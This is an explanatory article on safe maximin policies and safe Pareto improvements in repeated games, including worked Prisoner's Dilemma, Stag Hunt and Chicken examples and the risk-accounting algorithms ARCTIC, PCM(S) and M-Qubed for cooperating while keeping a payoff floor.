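# Safe policies and safe Pareto improvements in games: how guarding against exploitation fits with cooperation

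## What is a safe policy, and why does cooperation seem to threaten it?

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, a safe policy is a rule of play that guarantees a minimum payoff against any opponent. A safe Pareto improvement changes how people play a game so that each of them does at least as well as they would have without the change. People, firms and states often gain by cooperating, but whoever cooperates gives the other side a chance to take the benefit and return nothing. Both ideas respond to this risk. Researchers who build software agents now face it in practice, because a program that drives or bargains for someone will meet programs that strangers built for their own purposes.

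### Three small games

A game consists of players, the actions available to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A player's payoff measures how much that player wants the outcome, counting everything the player cares about. A policy (a "strategy" in much of the literature) is a rule that specifies what a player does in every situation that can arise in the game.

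The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) puts the game's payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. The first number in each cell goes to the player who chooses the row, the second to the player who chooses the column.

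| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3/4, 3/4 | 0, 1 |
| Defect | 1, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

The row player earns 1/4 more by defecting, whatever the column player does: 1 instead of 3/4 against a cooperator, and 1/4 instead of 0 against a defector. The same is true for the column player. So both defect and get 1/4 each, although they could have got 3/4 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of policies in which no player can gain by changing policy alone. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off, and it is strict if at least one player gains. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a strict Pareto improvement, but neither player can bring it about alone.

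In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or each settle for a hare alone. The payoffs again come from Roman and colleagues.

| Stag Hunt | Stag (cooperate) | Hare (defect) |
|---|---|---|
| Stag (cooperate) | 1, 1 | 0, 3/4 |
| Hare (defect) | 3/4, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Here nobody has a reason to betray a partner who hunts stag, since joining them gives a payoff of 1 and hunting hare gives only 3/4. It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Doubt about the other player can still prevent cooperation, because hunting stag has the higher average payoff only if a player thinks the other will hunt stag with a probability above one half.

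Chicken has two drivers heading straight for each other. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, give it these payoffs:

| Chicken | Go straight | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0, 0 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| Swerve | 0.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

There are two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other does not, and each driver prefers a different one. In a third equilibrium, both drivers use a mixed strategy, which is a policy that picks actions at random with fixed probabilities. If each driver swerves with probability 1/2, each gets 0.75 on average whether they swerve or drive straight, so neither can do better by changing strategy. But they crash one time in four, and both would be better off if they both swerved.

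Many interactions are repeated games, in which a policy can depend on everything that has happened so far. This changes which outcomes players can sustain. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses the example of "grim trigger", a policy that cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. If both players follow it and care enough about the future, neither gains by defecting. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above, they care enough if they value a payoff in the next round at least a third as much as the same payoff now. More generally, a family of results called the folk theorem shows that patient players can sustain almost any feasible division of payoffs in equilibrium, provided that each player gets at least as much as they would if everyone else conspired against them.

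### The most a player can guarantee

That proviso relies on a floor, meaning a payoff the player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Suppose the row player in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with probability p. The player's average payoff is 1 − p/4 against a cooperator and (1 − p)/4 against a defector. The defector is always the worse case, so the player maximizes the worst-case payoff by setting p to zero, which guarantees at least 1/4.

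This quantity is the maximin value: the highest average payoff that a player can guarantee whatever the others do. (Roman and colleagues call it the minimax value.) In symbols, with σ for the player's own policy, τ for the opponent's and u for the player's payoff,

v = max over σ of min over τ of E[u(σ, τ)].

A similar calculation shows that the maximin value of the Stag Hunt is also 1/4. A player who hunts stag with probability p averages 3/4 + p/4 against a stag hunter and (1 − p)/4 against a hare hunter. The second payoff is always lower, and it reaches its maximum of 1/4 only when the player always hunts hare. In Chicken, the maximin value is 0.5, and a player secures it by always swerving.

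A policy is safe if its expected payoff is at least v against every possible opponent, and ε-safe if its expected payoff is never more than ε below v. In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Stag Hunt, cooperating with probability p can lower the expected payoff to p/4 below v, so a policy is ε-safe exactly when p is at most 4ε. A player who accepts an expected payoff up to 0.01 below v can cooperate up to 4% of the time. Safety concerns average payoffs, so playing rock, paper, scissors at random is safe even though it loses a third of the games on average.

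Safety is easy to confuse with equilibrium, partly because the two coincide in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. As Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, an equilibrium policy in these games guarantees its payoff even if the opponent departs from equilibrium. This guarantee can fail in other games. In Chicken, a driver who follows the mixed equilibrium swerves half the time and averages only 0.25 against someone who never swerves, half of what a safe driver gets.

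Roman and colleagues make an error here. Their first proposition is that within any distance ε of a Nash equilibrium policy, including zero, there is an ε-safe policy. Their Stag Hunt is a counterexample, because hunting stag is an equilibrium policy and its worst-case payoff is 0. The proof assumes an opponent who plays to maximise their own payoff, but the definition of safety also covers an opponent who tries to do harm.

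### Why a safe player cannot go first

When the Prisoner's Dilemma is repeated for T rounds, a safe policy must earn an expected total of at least T/4 against every opponent. Suppose the opponent defects in every round. If the player cooperates with probability p in some round, the expected payoff for that round is (1 − p)/4, which is p/4 below the required average of 1/4 per round. No later round can make up the shortfall, because the opponent never cooperates. A safe player must therefore defect with certainty in every round against this opponent.

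In the first round, though, the player has seen nothing and cannot tell a constant defector from a willing partner, so the player must defect against everyone. The same reasoning applies in each later round if the other player has only defected so far. Roman and colleagues get the same result from a general bound. The probability of cooperating in the first round is at most ε divided by what a lone cooperator loses, so it is zero when ε is zero.

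An exactly safe player can't be the first to cooperate, but it can respond to cooperation. If the other player cooperates while the safe player defects, the safe player earns 1, which is 3/4 above the floor, and can risk that surplus later without breaking the guarantee. When two exactly safe players meet, each waits for the other to cooperate first, so each earns 1/4 a round for as long as the game lasts.

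This problem is more serious in the Stag Hunt than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is the better choice in any single round anyway. The argument about the first move still applies, because a lone stag hunter also gets 0 when hunting hare would have brought 1/4. But a player who is 90% confident that the other will hunt stag expects 0.9 from hunting stag and 0.7 from hunting hare, so playing safe lowers the player's expected payoff by 0.2 a round. If both players play safe, each gets a quarter of what they would have had by hunting stag together.

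Talking beforehand may not help the players cooperate. In the version of the game that Dafoe and colleagues use, a hare hunter gets the same payoff whatever the other player does and has no reason to lie about hunting stag, so an announcement can be enough for them to coordinate. But with the payoffs above, a player who secretly plans to hunt hare gains 1/2 by persuading the other to hunt stag. A player who insists on a guarantee against every opponent therefore has to allow for lying.

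Roman and colleagues ran 100-round Stag Hunts between trained programs and found that safe play protected an agent against an adversary but led to a low score against a copy of itself. Ordinary reinforcement learners, which learn from reward by trial and error, scored 99.5 each when paired with each other, but only 0.13 against an adversary that nearly always hunted hare. An agent designed to begin with exactly safe play scored 24.85 against that adversary, almost the full 25 that a safe policy guarantees. It scored 27 with a copy of itself and 94 with the ordinary learner, which was ready to hunt stag from the start. The exact figures matter little because these are small networks playing a two-action game, but the pattern fits the argument's prediction that a cautious agent does well once its partner has started to cooperate.

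### How cooperative AI frames the problem

Dafoe and colleagues proposed the name "cooperative AI" for research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They argue that AI's earlier successes came from games where safety and cooperation cannot conflict. Two-player zero-sum games such as chess, Go and two-player poker have solutions with worst-case guarantees, and the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. Games of pure conflict are rare. Two players with two actions each can rank the outcomes in 144 distinct ways, and the overwhelming majority of these contain some common interest. Using keywords as a rough proxy, Dafoe and colleagues found that 10 to 15% of the multi-agent work cited in machine learning papers nonetheless concerned pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics.

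Roman and colleagues argue that methods that train agents to cooperate also leave those agents more open to exploitation, meaning that an opponent can gain at their expense. An agent would have to always defect to be perfectly safe, but always cooperate to do as well as possible with partners who reward cooperation.

Conitzer and Oesterheld start from the claim that good intentions are not enough. In their example, two agents each provide half of a service and choose its quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as the worse half. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower number, or 2 each in a tie. Both would get 9 by choosing 7, but the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and get 2. A safe policy leads to the same result, because choosing 0 is the only way to guarantee at least 2. Repeating a game can help, but Conitzer and Oesterheld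 doubt that it is a complete answer. Some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once, and when repetition does work, it allows so many equilibria that each player may aim for a different one.

Hammond and colleagues warn that an agent that performs well among others with similar aims may fail when it meets a malicious one, so they want developers to test agents against varied partners and adversaries. They add that others can exploit an agent that commits itself to cooperating inflexibly. As an example from outside AI, they cite the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose "Endless Shrimp" offer some people have blamed for its bankruptcy.

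### Two ways out, and a second meaning of "safe"

One solution is to give up a little safety and spread the risk over many rounds. A grim-trigger player who meets a constant defector loses 1/4 in the first round and nothing after that, so the loss hardly matters over a thousand rounds. Roman and colleagues call the amount a player is willing to lose this way "risk capital" and argue that a small stock of it can grow as cooperation produces gains.

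The other way out is conditional commitment, a binding promise whose content depends on what the other players do or promise. Suppose the row player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can make a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the column player cooperates. Then either both players get 3/4 or both get 1/4, so the column player prefers to cooperate. As Dafoe and colleagues say, this solves the dilemma. It is also exactly safe, because the row player gets at least 1/4, the maximin value. So the trade-off that Roman and colleagues describe as unavoidable can disappear for players who have such a promise, though it still applies to players who must act without one. Making the promise binding is difficult. Contracts can do it, and so might computer programs that read each other before they act, but Dafoe and colleagues judge conditional promises by a single party to be much harder to construct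 than unconditional ones.

Commitment carries its own risk, as the game of Chicken shows. A driver who credibly commits to going straight forces the other to swerve, but if both commit at once, they crash. Safe Pareto improvements address such clashes, and Hammond and colleagues list them among the uses of transparency and commitment between agents. "Safe" means something different here than it does in "safe policy". A safe policy guarantees a player at least a fixed payoff, the maximin value, against any opponent, whereas a safe Pareto improvement guarantees each player at least what they would have received by default, if nobody had changed anything, whatever that default would have been.

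Neither guarantee implies the other. Suppose the two drivers fit their cars with better bumpers, so that a crash gives each of them 0.25 instead of 0, and otherwise drive exactly as they would have. Neither can end up worse off than under the default, so the change is safe in the second sense, but a driver who crashes still gets less than the 0.5 that swerving guarantees. Always swerving is safe in the first sense but not the second, because a driver who would otherwise have gone straight against an opponent who swerved gets 1 instead of 1.5.

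## How much cooperation can a small, bounded risk buy?

An exactly safe player can never cooperate first, but it can risk a surplus that another player has given it. Researchers worked out the rules for doing this in two-player zero-sum games, mostly poker, where the aim was to beat weak opponents. The central results are in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015), the journal version of a 2012 conference paper. Roman and colleagues later extended the idea to games in which both sides can gain.

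### Living off gifts

An equilibrium policy in a zero-sum game guarantees the maximin value v, but it often earns little extra from an opponent who plays badly. To earn more, a player has to depart from equilibrium, which exposes the player to exploitation. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) reports that Ganzfried and Sandholm at first conjectured that nobody could exploit an opponent without putting v at risk. They later disproved this conjecture using what they call gifts. An opponent makes a gift by playing a strategy that is not a best response to one of the player's equilibrium policies. A player who follows that equilibrium policy then earns more than v without taking any risk.

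Only some of an opponent's mistakes are gifts, meaning mistakes that a player gains from without taking any risk. In rock, paper, scissors, always playing rock is a mistake, but a player who picks at random still only breaks even against it. To profit, the player must choose paper more often, and the opponent could then switch to scissors. Suppose the opponent can also forfeit a round, which always loses them 1 point and gives it to the player. After one forfeit, the player can safely play paper for certain in the next round, because the most they can lose is the point they just gained.

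The general method is to keep a running account, k, which starts at zero. In each round the player may choose any policy σ whose worst-case payoff is at most k below v. After seeing the opponent's action a, the player updates the account:

k(next) = k + u(σ, a) − v.

Here u(σ, a) is the average payoff of the player's policy against that action. Since the policy can never lose more than k, k never falls below zero. At the end of the game, k equals the sum of the differences between these average payoffs and v, so the player's expected total is at least v per round against any opponent. One of Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms, called Risk What You've Won in Expectation, plays the best response to a model of the opponent each round, choosing among policies that risk at most k. Another lets k build up until it covers the possible loss from an unrestricted best response.

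The words "in expectation" are essential, because a player who risks winnings that came from luck can average less than the maximin value. Suppose a player of ordinary rock, paper, scissors picks at random in round one. If they win, they play rock for certain in round two, and an adversary answers with paper. Otherwise they play at random again. The first round averages 0. They lose 1 in the second round in the third of cases where they won the first, so the two rounds together average −1/3, below the maximin value of 0. This happens because the player gives back lucky wins but has no way to recover unlucky losses. The account avoids this because a random policy's average payoff against any of the three moves is 0, so a lucky win adds nothing to the account.

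The accounting is harder in poker, because a player sees how the opponent played the cards they held but not how they would have played others. Jeary and Turrini's version of the update assumes that the opponent's policy was as damaging as the observed actions and cards allow. An earlier algorithm that they describe, safe policy selection, also adds a small allowance each round, which shrinks as the game goes on. Its proof of safety covers only infinitely long play.

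More recent work often fixes the risk in advance. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, compute the worst-case loss of every complete policy before an agent plays it, and reject any policy whose loss exceeds a set budget. They audited 36,000 hands across three small games and found no breach. Their budget applies to each hand separately, so an agent could lose that amount on average in every hand. Ganzfried and Sandholm's account instead bounds the loss over the whole game.

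In a zero-sum game, how much a player can gain by accepting a given risk depends on the game. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the sides match. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that a policy which misses at most 1 − λ of the available gain in this game must carry a risk of at least 1 + λ, so reducing the bound on missed gain raises the minimum risk by the same amount. The tradeoff can be better in larger games. Against one strongly flawed opponent in Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker, Li and Huang found that a hedged policy captured 46% of the possible gain with 6% of the exposure of an unrestricted best response.

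### Why cooperation can multiply the stake

The argument about the account uses only the player's own payoffs and the maximin value, so the game need not be zero-sum. It also applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the other player's cooperation works as a gift.

In a zero-sum game, the giver loses exactly what the receiver gains, so gifts come from mistakes, and a competent opponent stops making them. But with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs that Roman and colleagues use, a player who cooperates gives up 1/4 and raises the other player's payoff by 3/4, whatever the other does. If the other player returns the favor, the first player gains 3/4 after giving up 1/4, and can then risk more on cooperation. This is why Roman and colleagues compare cooperation to investing risk capital.

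Their algorithm, ARCTIC, takes its name from the initials of the paper's title. It represents caution and trust as two beliefs about the opponent:

- The adversarial belief is that the opponent will do whatever hurts the player most. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, that means defecting.
- The cooperation-promoting belief is that the opponent will reciprocate. If the player cooperates with at least some threshold probability x, the opponent's later cooperation will not fall, and if the player cooperates less than that, it will not rise. ARCTIC uses the extreme version, in which the opponent later cooperates always or never.

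ARCTIC gives the cooperation-promoting belief a weight of ε and the adversarial belief a weight of 1 − ε, and plays a best response to the mixture. When ε is 0, it plays safe. After each round, it updates ε by adding its policy's expected payoff against the opponent's action and subtracting v, then caps the result at 1. This ε is the same running account that Ganzfried and Sandholm use.

In a single round with payoffs between 0 and 1, putting weight ε on a cooperative opponent limits the loss to ε. A best response to the mixture has an expected payoff of at least v, because the mixture is never worse than a pure adversary. The cooperative opponent contributes at most ε of that payoff, so the player still expects at least v − ε if the opponent turns out to be an adversary.

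Poker research also combines a hopeful model with a worst case. A "restricted Nash response" assumes that the opponent follows a model with some fixed probability and otherwise plays freely. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) proposes a version for games that are not zero-sum or have more than two players. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini let an agent set its confidence in a prediction separately from the risk it will tolerate. ARCTIC adds a weight that grows as the agent gains from cooperation.

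ARCTIC's safety guarantee is slightly weaker than Roman and colleagues state. Its best response takes future rounds into account, and a long future makes even a small chance of cooperation attractive. In their Prisoner's Dilemma simulations, a payoff one round later counts for 90% as much as one now. Their condition then lets ARCTIC cooperate with certainty once ε reaches about 0.037, although doing so puts 0.25 at risk in that round. The limit of ε assumes payoffs between 0 and 1, but a stream of future payoffs can be worth up to 10. ARCTIC can therefore lose more than its capital allows. The excess is small if the agent goes back to defecting when its capital runs out, because it is then less than the loss from cooperating once while the other player defects.

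### How fast can trust grow?

Proposition 5 in Roman and colleagues' paper concerns the speed at which an ε-safe player can come to cooperate with a partner who reciprocates. Here ε is the total expected loss the player accepts over the whole game. Write α(k) for the probability of cooperating in round k, counting from zero, and P − S for what a lone cooperator loses: the payoff P from mutual defection minus the payoff S from cooperating alone. The player can risk its initial ε plus everything it has since won in expectation, so

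α(k) = (ε + expected winnings before round k) / (P − S).

Roman and colleagues assume that the partner's response in each round brings winnings of d times the player's probability of cooperating in the round before. Subtracting the formula for one round from the formula for the next gives

α(k) = α(k − 1) + C·α(k − 2), with C = d/(P − S).

If C is 1, this is the Fibonacci rule, in which each term is the sum of the previous two and the ratio of each term to the one before it approaches the golden ratio. For other values of C, the long-run growth factor per round is (1 + √(1 + 4C))/2.

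In the Prisoner's Dilemma, P − S is 1/4, and mutual cooperation yields 1/2 more than mutual defection. Setting d to 1/2 gives C = 2 and a growth factor of 2. A player who accepts a total risk of 0.01 can begin by cooperating with probability 0.01 ÷ 0.25, or 4%. The top row below applies the recursion from that 4% start. The bottom row is a stricter calculation that counts the player's loss each time they cooperate alone, and assumes that the partner cooperates with the probability the player used one round earlier.

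| Probability of cooperating in round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion | 4% | 4% | 12% | 20% | 44% | 84% | 100% |
| Charging for lone cooperation | 4% | 0% | 12% | 0% | 36% | 0% | 100% |

In both calculations, the player first cooperates with certainty in the seventh round. In the stricter one, the probability of cooperating drops below 1 in the eighth round, then stays at 1 from the ninth round on. Under the recursion, the slow start earns the player about 2.7 points less than full cooperation from the beginning would, whether the game lasts 100 rounds or 1,000.

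The published proof starts with a slip. Its formula gives a first probability of ε/(P − S), but the proof then sets that probability to ε, which would be 1% here instead of 4%, so the printed limit on cooperation is too low by a factor of four in this game. The correction multiplies the limit by a constant and does not change the growth rate. The printed formula also gives about seven rounds, since 0.01 must double between six and seven times to reach 1.

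A hidden assumption matters much more, which is that each player can see that the other was 4% likely to cooperate. Roman and colleagues do say that the partner in their model can view intended mixed strategies, but in most games players see only each other's actions.

Suppose the partner defects until it sees the player cooperate. Until then it looks exactly like a constant defector, and against a constant defector, a player with a total risk of 0.01 can cooperate alone only 0.04 times on average, however long the game lasts. So there is at least a 96% chance that the player never cooperates and both sides defect to the end. The expected winnings in the recursion average over that 96% and the remaining 4%, but the player cannot use winnings from one course of play to cover risks in another.

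The gradual growth in the table is therefore realistic mainly where players can cooperate partially and see how much the other cooperates. For example, two firms that pool their data could each share 4% of it, check what they receive, and share more the next month. Where cooperation is all or nothing, accepting a small risk gives a chance of full cooperation rather than a small amount of it.

The risk is still worth taking. Over 1,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation yields about 500 points more than mutual defection, so a 4% chance of starting it brings an expected gain of about 20 points, against an expected loss of at most 0.01. A player willing to risk 0.25 points in total can cooperate once for certain, which is enough to start cooperation with any partner who reciprocates.

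### What happened in the experiments

Roman and colleagues first simulated ARCTIC directly for 100 rounds, with players acting at random 5% of the time, and averaged the results over 200 runs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ARCTIC reached the threshold level of cooperation within a few rounds when its partner played tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. With another ARCTIC player, it took until about round 90, according to the paper's graphs.

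They then trained small neural networks by reinforcement learning, with the threshold x set to one half. They gave an agent a belief by training it in a world where the belief was true. In that world, once the agent had cooperated enough, its opponents received the agent's reward on top of their own, which gave them a reason to help it. The scores below are ARCTIC's totals over 100 rounds, averaged over three training seeds and 300 games. The "unguarded cooperator" is an agent trained on the cooperation-promoting belief alone.

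| ARCTIC's partner | Prisoner's Dilemma, starting ε = 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma, starting ε = 1 | Stag Hunt, starting ε = 0 | Stag Hunt, starting ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 34.12 | 45.35 | 27.02 | 73.36 |
| Unguarded cooperator | 57.84 | 56.23 | 93.52 | 94.56 |
| Ordinary learner | 24.83 | 24.65 | 94.31 | 95.19 |
| Adversary | 24.82 | 24.64 | 24.85 | 24.60 |

The maximin value over 100 rounds is 25 in both games. Full cooperation would bring 75 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 100 in the Stag Hunt.

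Against the adversary, ARCTIC comes within half a point of the floor in every case but does fall slightly short, so the trained networks only approximate the guarantee. By contrast, the adversary exploited the unguarded cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma, scoring 70.34 to the cooperator's 9.89.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ARCTIC scored 34.12 with a copy of itself. Because of the threshold, the right comparison is 50, the score when both players cooperate half the time, rather than 75, the score for full cooperation. An agent that believes cooperating half the time is enough has no reason to do more. Even the unguarded cooperator scored only 55.21 with its own copy. ARCTIC's score corresponds to cooperating about 18% of the time, while ordinary learners almost never cooperated and scored 25.01 together.

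The Stag Hunt score of 27.02 can't be excused in the same way. Two players with no capital are both exactly safe, and each waits for the other to go first. Both receive exactly the maximin value, so the update adds zero and neither ever gains capital to risk. Cooperation can only start by accident, through the random actions in the simulations or the remaining randomness of a trained network. This problem does not arise with the ordinary learner, because it supplies the first gift.

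Allowing some risk at the start resolves the deadlock. Setting ε to 1 at the beginning raised the Stag Hunt score between copies from 27.02 to 73.36 and lowered the score against the adversary by 0.25, the loss from hunting stag alone once. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same change raised the score between copies by 11 points and lowered the score against the adversary by 0.18. Roman and colleagues report no measure of spread, and with three seeds, differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise. Noise is unlikely to explain the 46-point gain in the Stag Hunt.

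However, a starting capital of 1 is not a tiny risk. In either game it would cover the losses from cooperating alone four times, and it puts all of the agent's initial belief on a friendly partner. The experiments support the claim that agents can achieve a great deal of cooperation by risking the losses from a few rounds of a partner's defection. They did not test a starting capital as small as the 0.01 in the worked example, so they do not show that it would be enough for two cautious agents to start cooperating.

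### What the player has to know beforehand

ARCTIC needs the maximin value v before the game begins because it measures every gain and loss against v, so an error in v undermines its guarantee. Suppose a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma believes that v is 0.2 when it is really 0.25. Each round of mutual defection then seems to gain the player 0.05. After four such rounds, the apparent gains are enough to offset the loss from cooperating once while the opponent defects. A constant defector can therefore get the player to cooperate in one round out of five, forever. This lowers the player's average payoff to 0.2, its mistaken estimate of v.

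In a two-action game, a player can compute the maximin value v by hand, but in large games even good algorithms only approximate it. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace v with the worst-case payoff of a policy the player already has. This payoff may be lower than v, and the player gives up the difference, but the account then uses a payoff that the existing policy can guarantee.

ARCTIC also needs a criterion for what counts as cooperation. Single actions have obvious labels in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, but cooperation in a richer environment may consist of long sequences of actions. For their trained agents, Roman and colleagues inferred cooperation from payoffs. If a player received more than the maximin value in a round, they counted the other player as having cooperated. This works perfectly in their two games, where no player can get more than 1/4 unless the other cooperates.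 In a larger game, a player might exceed its maximin value through its own skill or an opponent's blunder, and the agent would then mistake this for cooperation.

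## Can a learning algorithm keep a payoff floor and still learn to cooperate?

Many learning algorithms start with less information than ARCTIC. None of those below has the opponent's policy in advance, and some never receive the opponent's payoffs.

Game theorists have known since the 1950s that a learning algorithm can keep a payoff floor. In the long run, a "no-regret" algorithm earns at least as much per round as the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves. That action would have earned at least the maximin value v, so the algorithm does too. But this comparison holds the opponent's moves fixed. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Against any fixed sequence of moves, defecting earns 1/4 more per round than cooperating, so a no-regret algorithm must end up defecting almost all the time. It then earns about 1/4 per round, whereas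 steady cooperation would have earned 3/4.

### A different promise for each kind of opponent

Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, proposed a standard that leaves room for partners like tit-for-tat. The designer first names a target set, meaning the kinds of opponent the algorithm should do especially well against. For two players, the criterion has three parts:

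- Targeted optimality: against an opponent in the target set, the algorithm's average payoff is at least B − ε, where B is the average payoff of a best response to that opponent.
- Auto-compatibility: when the algorithm plays a copy of itself, the average payoffs are Pareto efficient, so no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off.
- Safety: against any opponent at all, the average payoff is at least v − ε.

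For any positive ε and δ the designer chooses, the algorithm must meet these conditions with probability at least 1 − δ after some finite initial period. This period is allowed because early moves can do permanent damage. For example, the learner might face either a grim-trigger opponent, who cooperates until the learner defects and then defects forever, or an opponent who responds that way the first time the learner cooperates. Whatever the learner does first, one of these opponents would never cooperate with it again. Powers and colleagues therefore compare an algorithm with the best it could still achieve after the initial period.

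"Safety" is a weaker guarantee here than ε-safety over a whole game, because ε limits the average loss per round in the long run. A learner who cooperates for 1,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma while the other player defects loses 250 points, which averages 0.01 a round if the game lasts 25,000 rounds. A learner with a payoff floor can therefore start cooperating before the other player does.

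The first algorithm, PCM(S), targets stationary opponents, who choose their actions with the same probabilities in every round. It begins by playing one action for a fixed number of rounds, then another for the same number. A copy of PCM(S) does the same, so its recent moves differ from its overall record, whereas a stationary opponent's recent moves resemble its record. If the opponent looks stationary, PCM(S) plays a best response. Otherwise it treats the opponent as a possible copy and works out a cycle of joint moves that maximizes the sum of the payoffs while giving each player at least their maximin value. Copies that have picked different cycles switch at random until they agree. If payoffs then fall more than ε short of what the cycle should bring, PCM(S) falls back on its maximin policy.

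A second version handles opponents whose moves depend on the last k rounds, such as tit-for-tat. It must encounter every possible k-round history often enough to learn how the opponent responds, and the number of histories grows exponentially with k. A third version, for two players only, starts by trying to teach the opponent to play toward a chosen outcome, one that gives it a good payoff and gives the opponent at least their maximin value. It punishes the opponent for departing from that outcome, and returns to the maximin policy if its average payoff drops below v.

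Powers and colleagues proved that the algorithms meet the criterion for their target sets, then tested them on a large standard collection of games. With payoffs running from −1 to 1, two copies of PCM(S) averaged 0.496. The best rival algorithm averaged 0.400 with a copy of itself, and two players following their maximin policies averaged 0.103. However, every player in these tests knew the full payoff table for both sides. Without it, PCM(S) could not work out which joint outcomes to aim for.

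### M-Qubed: optimism with a cap on losses

Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, dropped that requirement. Their algorithm, M-Qubed, which they first published in 2005, knows its own payoffs and sees the other player's actions but never the other player's payoffs. It therefore can't tell at the start whether it is in a contest or a partnership. It works as follows:

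1. It stores a "Q-value" for each action in each situation, where the situation is normally just the pair of moves in the last round. A Q-value estimates the total future payoff from taking that action, with each payoff counting 95% as much as one a round earlier. M-Qubed sets every Q-value to 20 at the start, which is what a player would get from receiving the highest possible payoff, 1, forever.
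2. After each round, it moves the relevant Q-value toward the payoff it has just received plus the discounted value of the new situation. Since all the estimates start too high, an action looks worse the more M-Qubed uses it, and the algorithm turns to others. The estimates sink until some pattern of play delivers what its Q-value promises. In Crandall and Goodrich's Prisoner's Dilemma, permanent mutual cooperation is worth 12 and permanent mutual defection 4, so two sinking learners can come to rest at cooperation first.
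3. It plays the action with the highest Q-value, unless that value is no higher than the maximin policy would guarantee. In that case it plays the maximin policy.
4. It keeps a total of how far its payoffs have fallen short of v. If this total ever reaches a preset tolerance, it plays the maximin policy for the rest of the game.

Crandall and Goodrich describe a gradual shift toward caution as losses grow. But in their printed formulas, the cautious rule also picks the action with the highest Q-value until the loss tolerance runs out, so the protection comes from the cap on losses itself.

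The cap is enough to prove security, which means an average payoff of at least v in the long run against any opponent. If the losses reach the tolerance, the maximin policy prevents any further expected loss. The total expected loss is therefore bounded, and the average loss per round shrinks toward zero.

M-Qubed's bound allows large total losses. With two players, two actions each and the published settings, the tolerance is between 200 and 400 points. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player loses 0.2 points by cooperating alone, an opponent could get M-Qubed to do so at least 1,000 times before the cap took effect. Spread over the 300,000 rounds of the paper's experiments, the tolerance is roughly 0.001 points a round. ARCTIC, by comparison, started with a capital of at most 1.

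Crandall and Goodrich want a good learner to offer security, coordination (reaching the best outcome when interests coincide) and cooperation (reaching a good compromise when interests conflict). They proved that M-Qubed offers security, but observed coordination and cooperation only in experiments. Playing against a copy of itself in ten different games, M-Qubed came close to the Nash bargaining solution in nine. That solution maximizes the product of the two players' gains over their maximin values. In the tenth game the players had to take turns, which M-Qubed learned consistently only when it could remember more than one round.

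They also ran a round-robin tournament among 17 learning algorithms in twelve games, with 50 repetitions. Some of the results were:

| Game | Maximin value | M-Qubed's average | Highest average | M-Qubed's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.2 | 0.301 | 0.301 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.5 | 0.620 | 0.679 | 3 |
| Chicken | 0.33 | 0.763 | 0.920 | 8 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.941 | 10 |
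| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 1 |
| All twelve games | varies | 0.616 | 0.616 | 1 |

M-Qubed's winning score in the Prisoner's Dilemma is only half the 0.6 that mutual cooperation brings, which suggests that few of the other algorithms cooperated for long. It did worst in games such as Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome. Algorithms that kept playing for the outcome they preferred did better there.

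Crandall and Goodrich also ran tournaments in which successful algorithms took over a growing share of a population, then repeated them with parts of M-Qubed removed. Without the optimistic starting values, M-Qubed's average share fell to almost nothing in games with any common interest. Without the maximin policy and the cap, its share halved in games of pure conflict. M-Qubed's cooperation therefore came from the starting values, which carry no guarantee.

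### Algorithms that learn to punish

M-Qubed has no deliberate way to make a selfish partner cooperate. Another line of work treats the choice of an algorithm as a move in a larger game. Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "learning equilibrium" in 2003 for a set of algorithms, one for each player, in which no player can raise their long-run average payoff by switching to a different algorithm. Unlike an ordinary equilibrium policy, which fits one known game, a learning equilibrium has to hold for a whole class of games, and the players learn which game they are in as they play.

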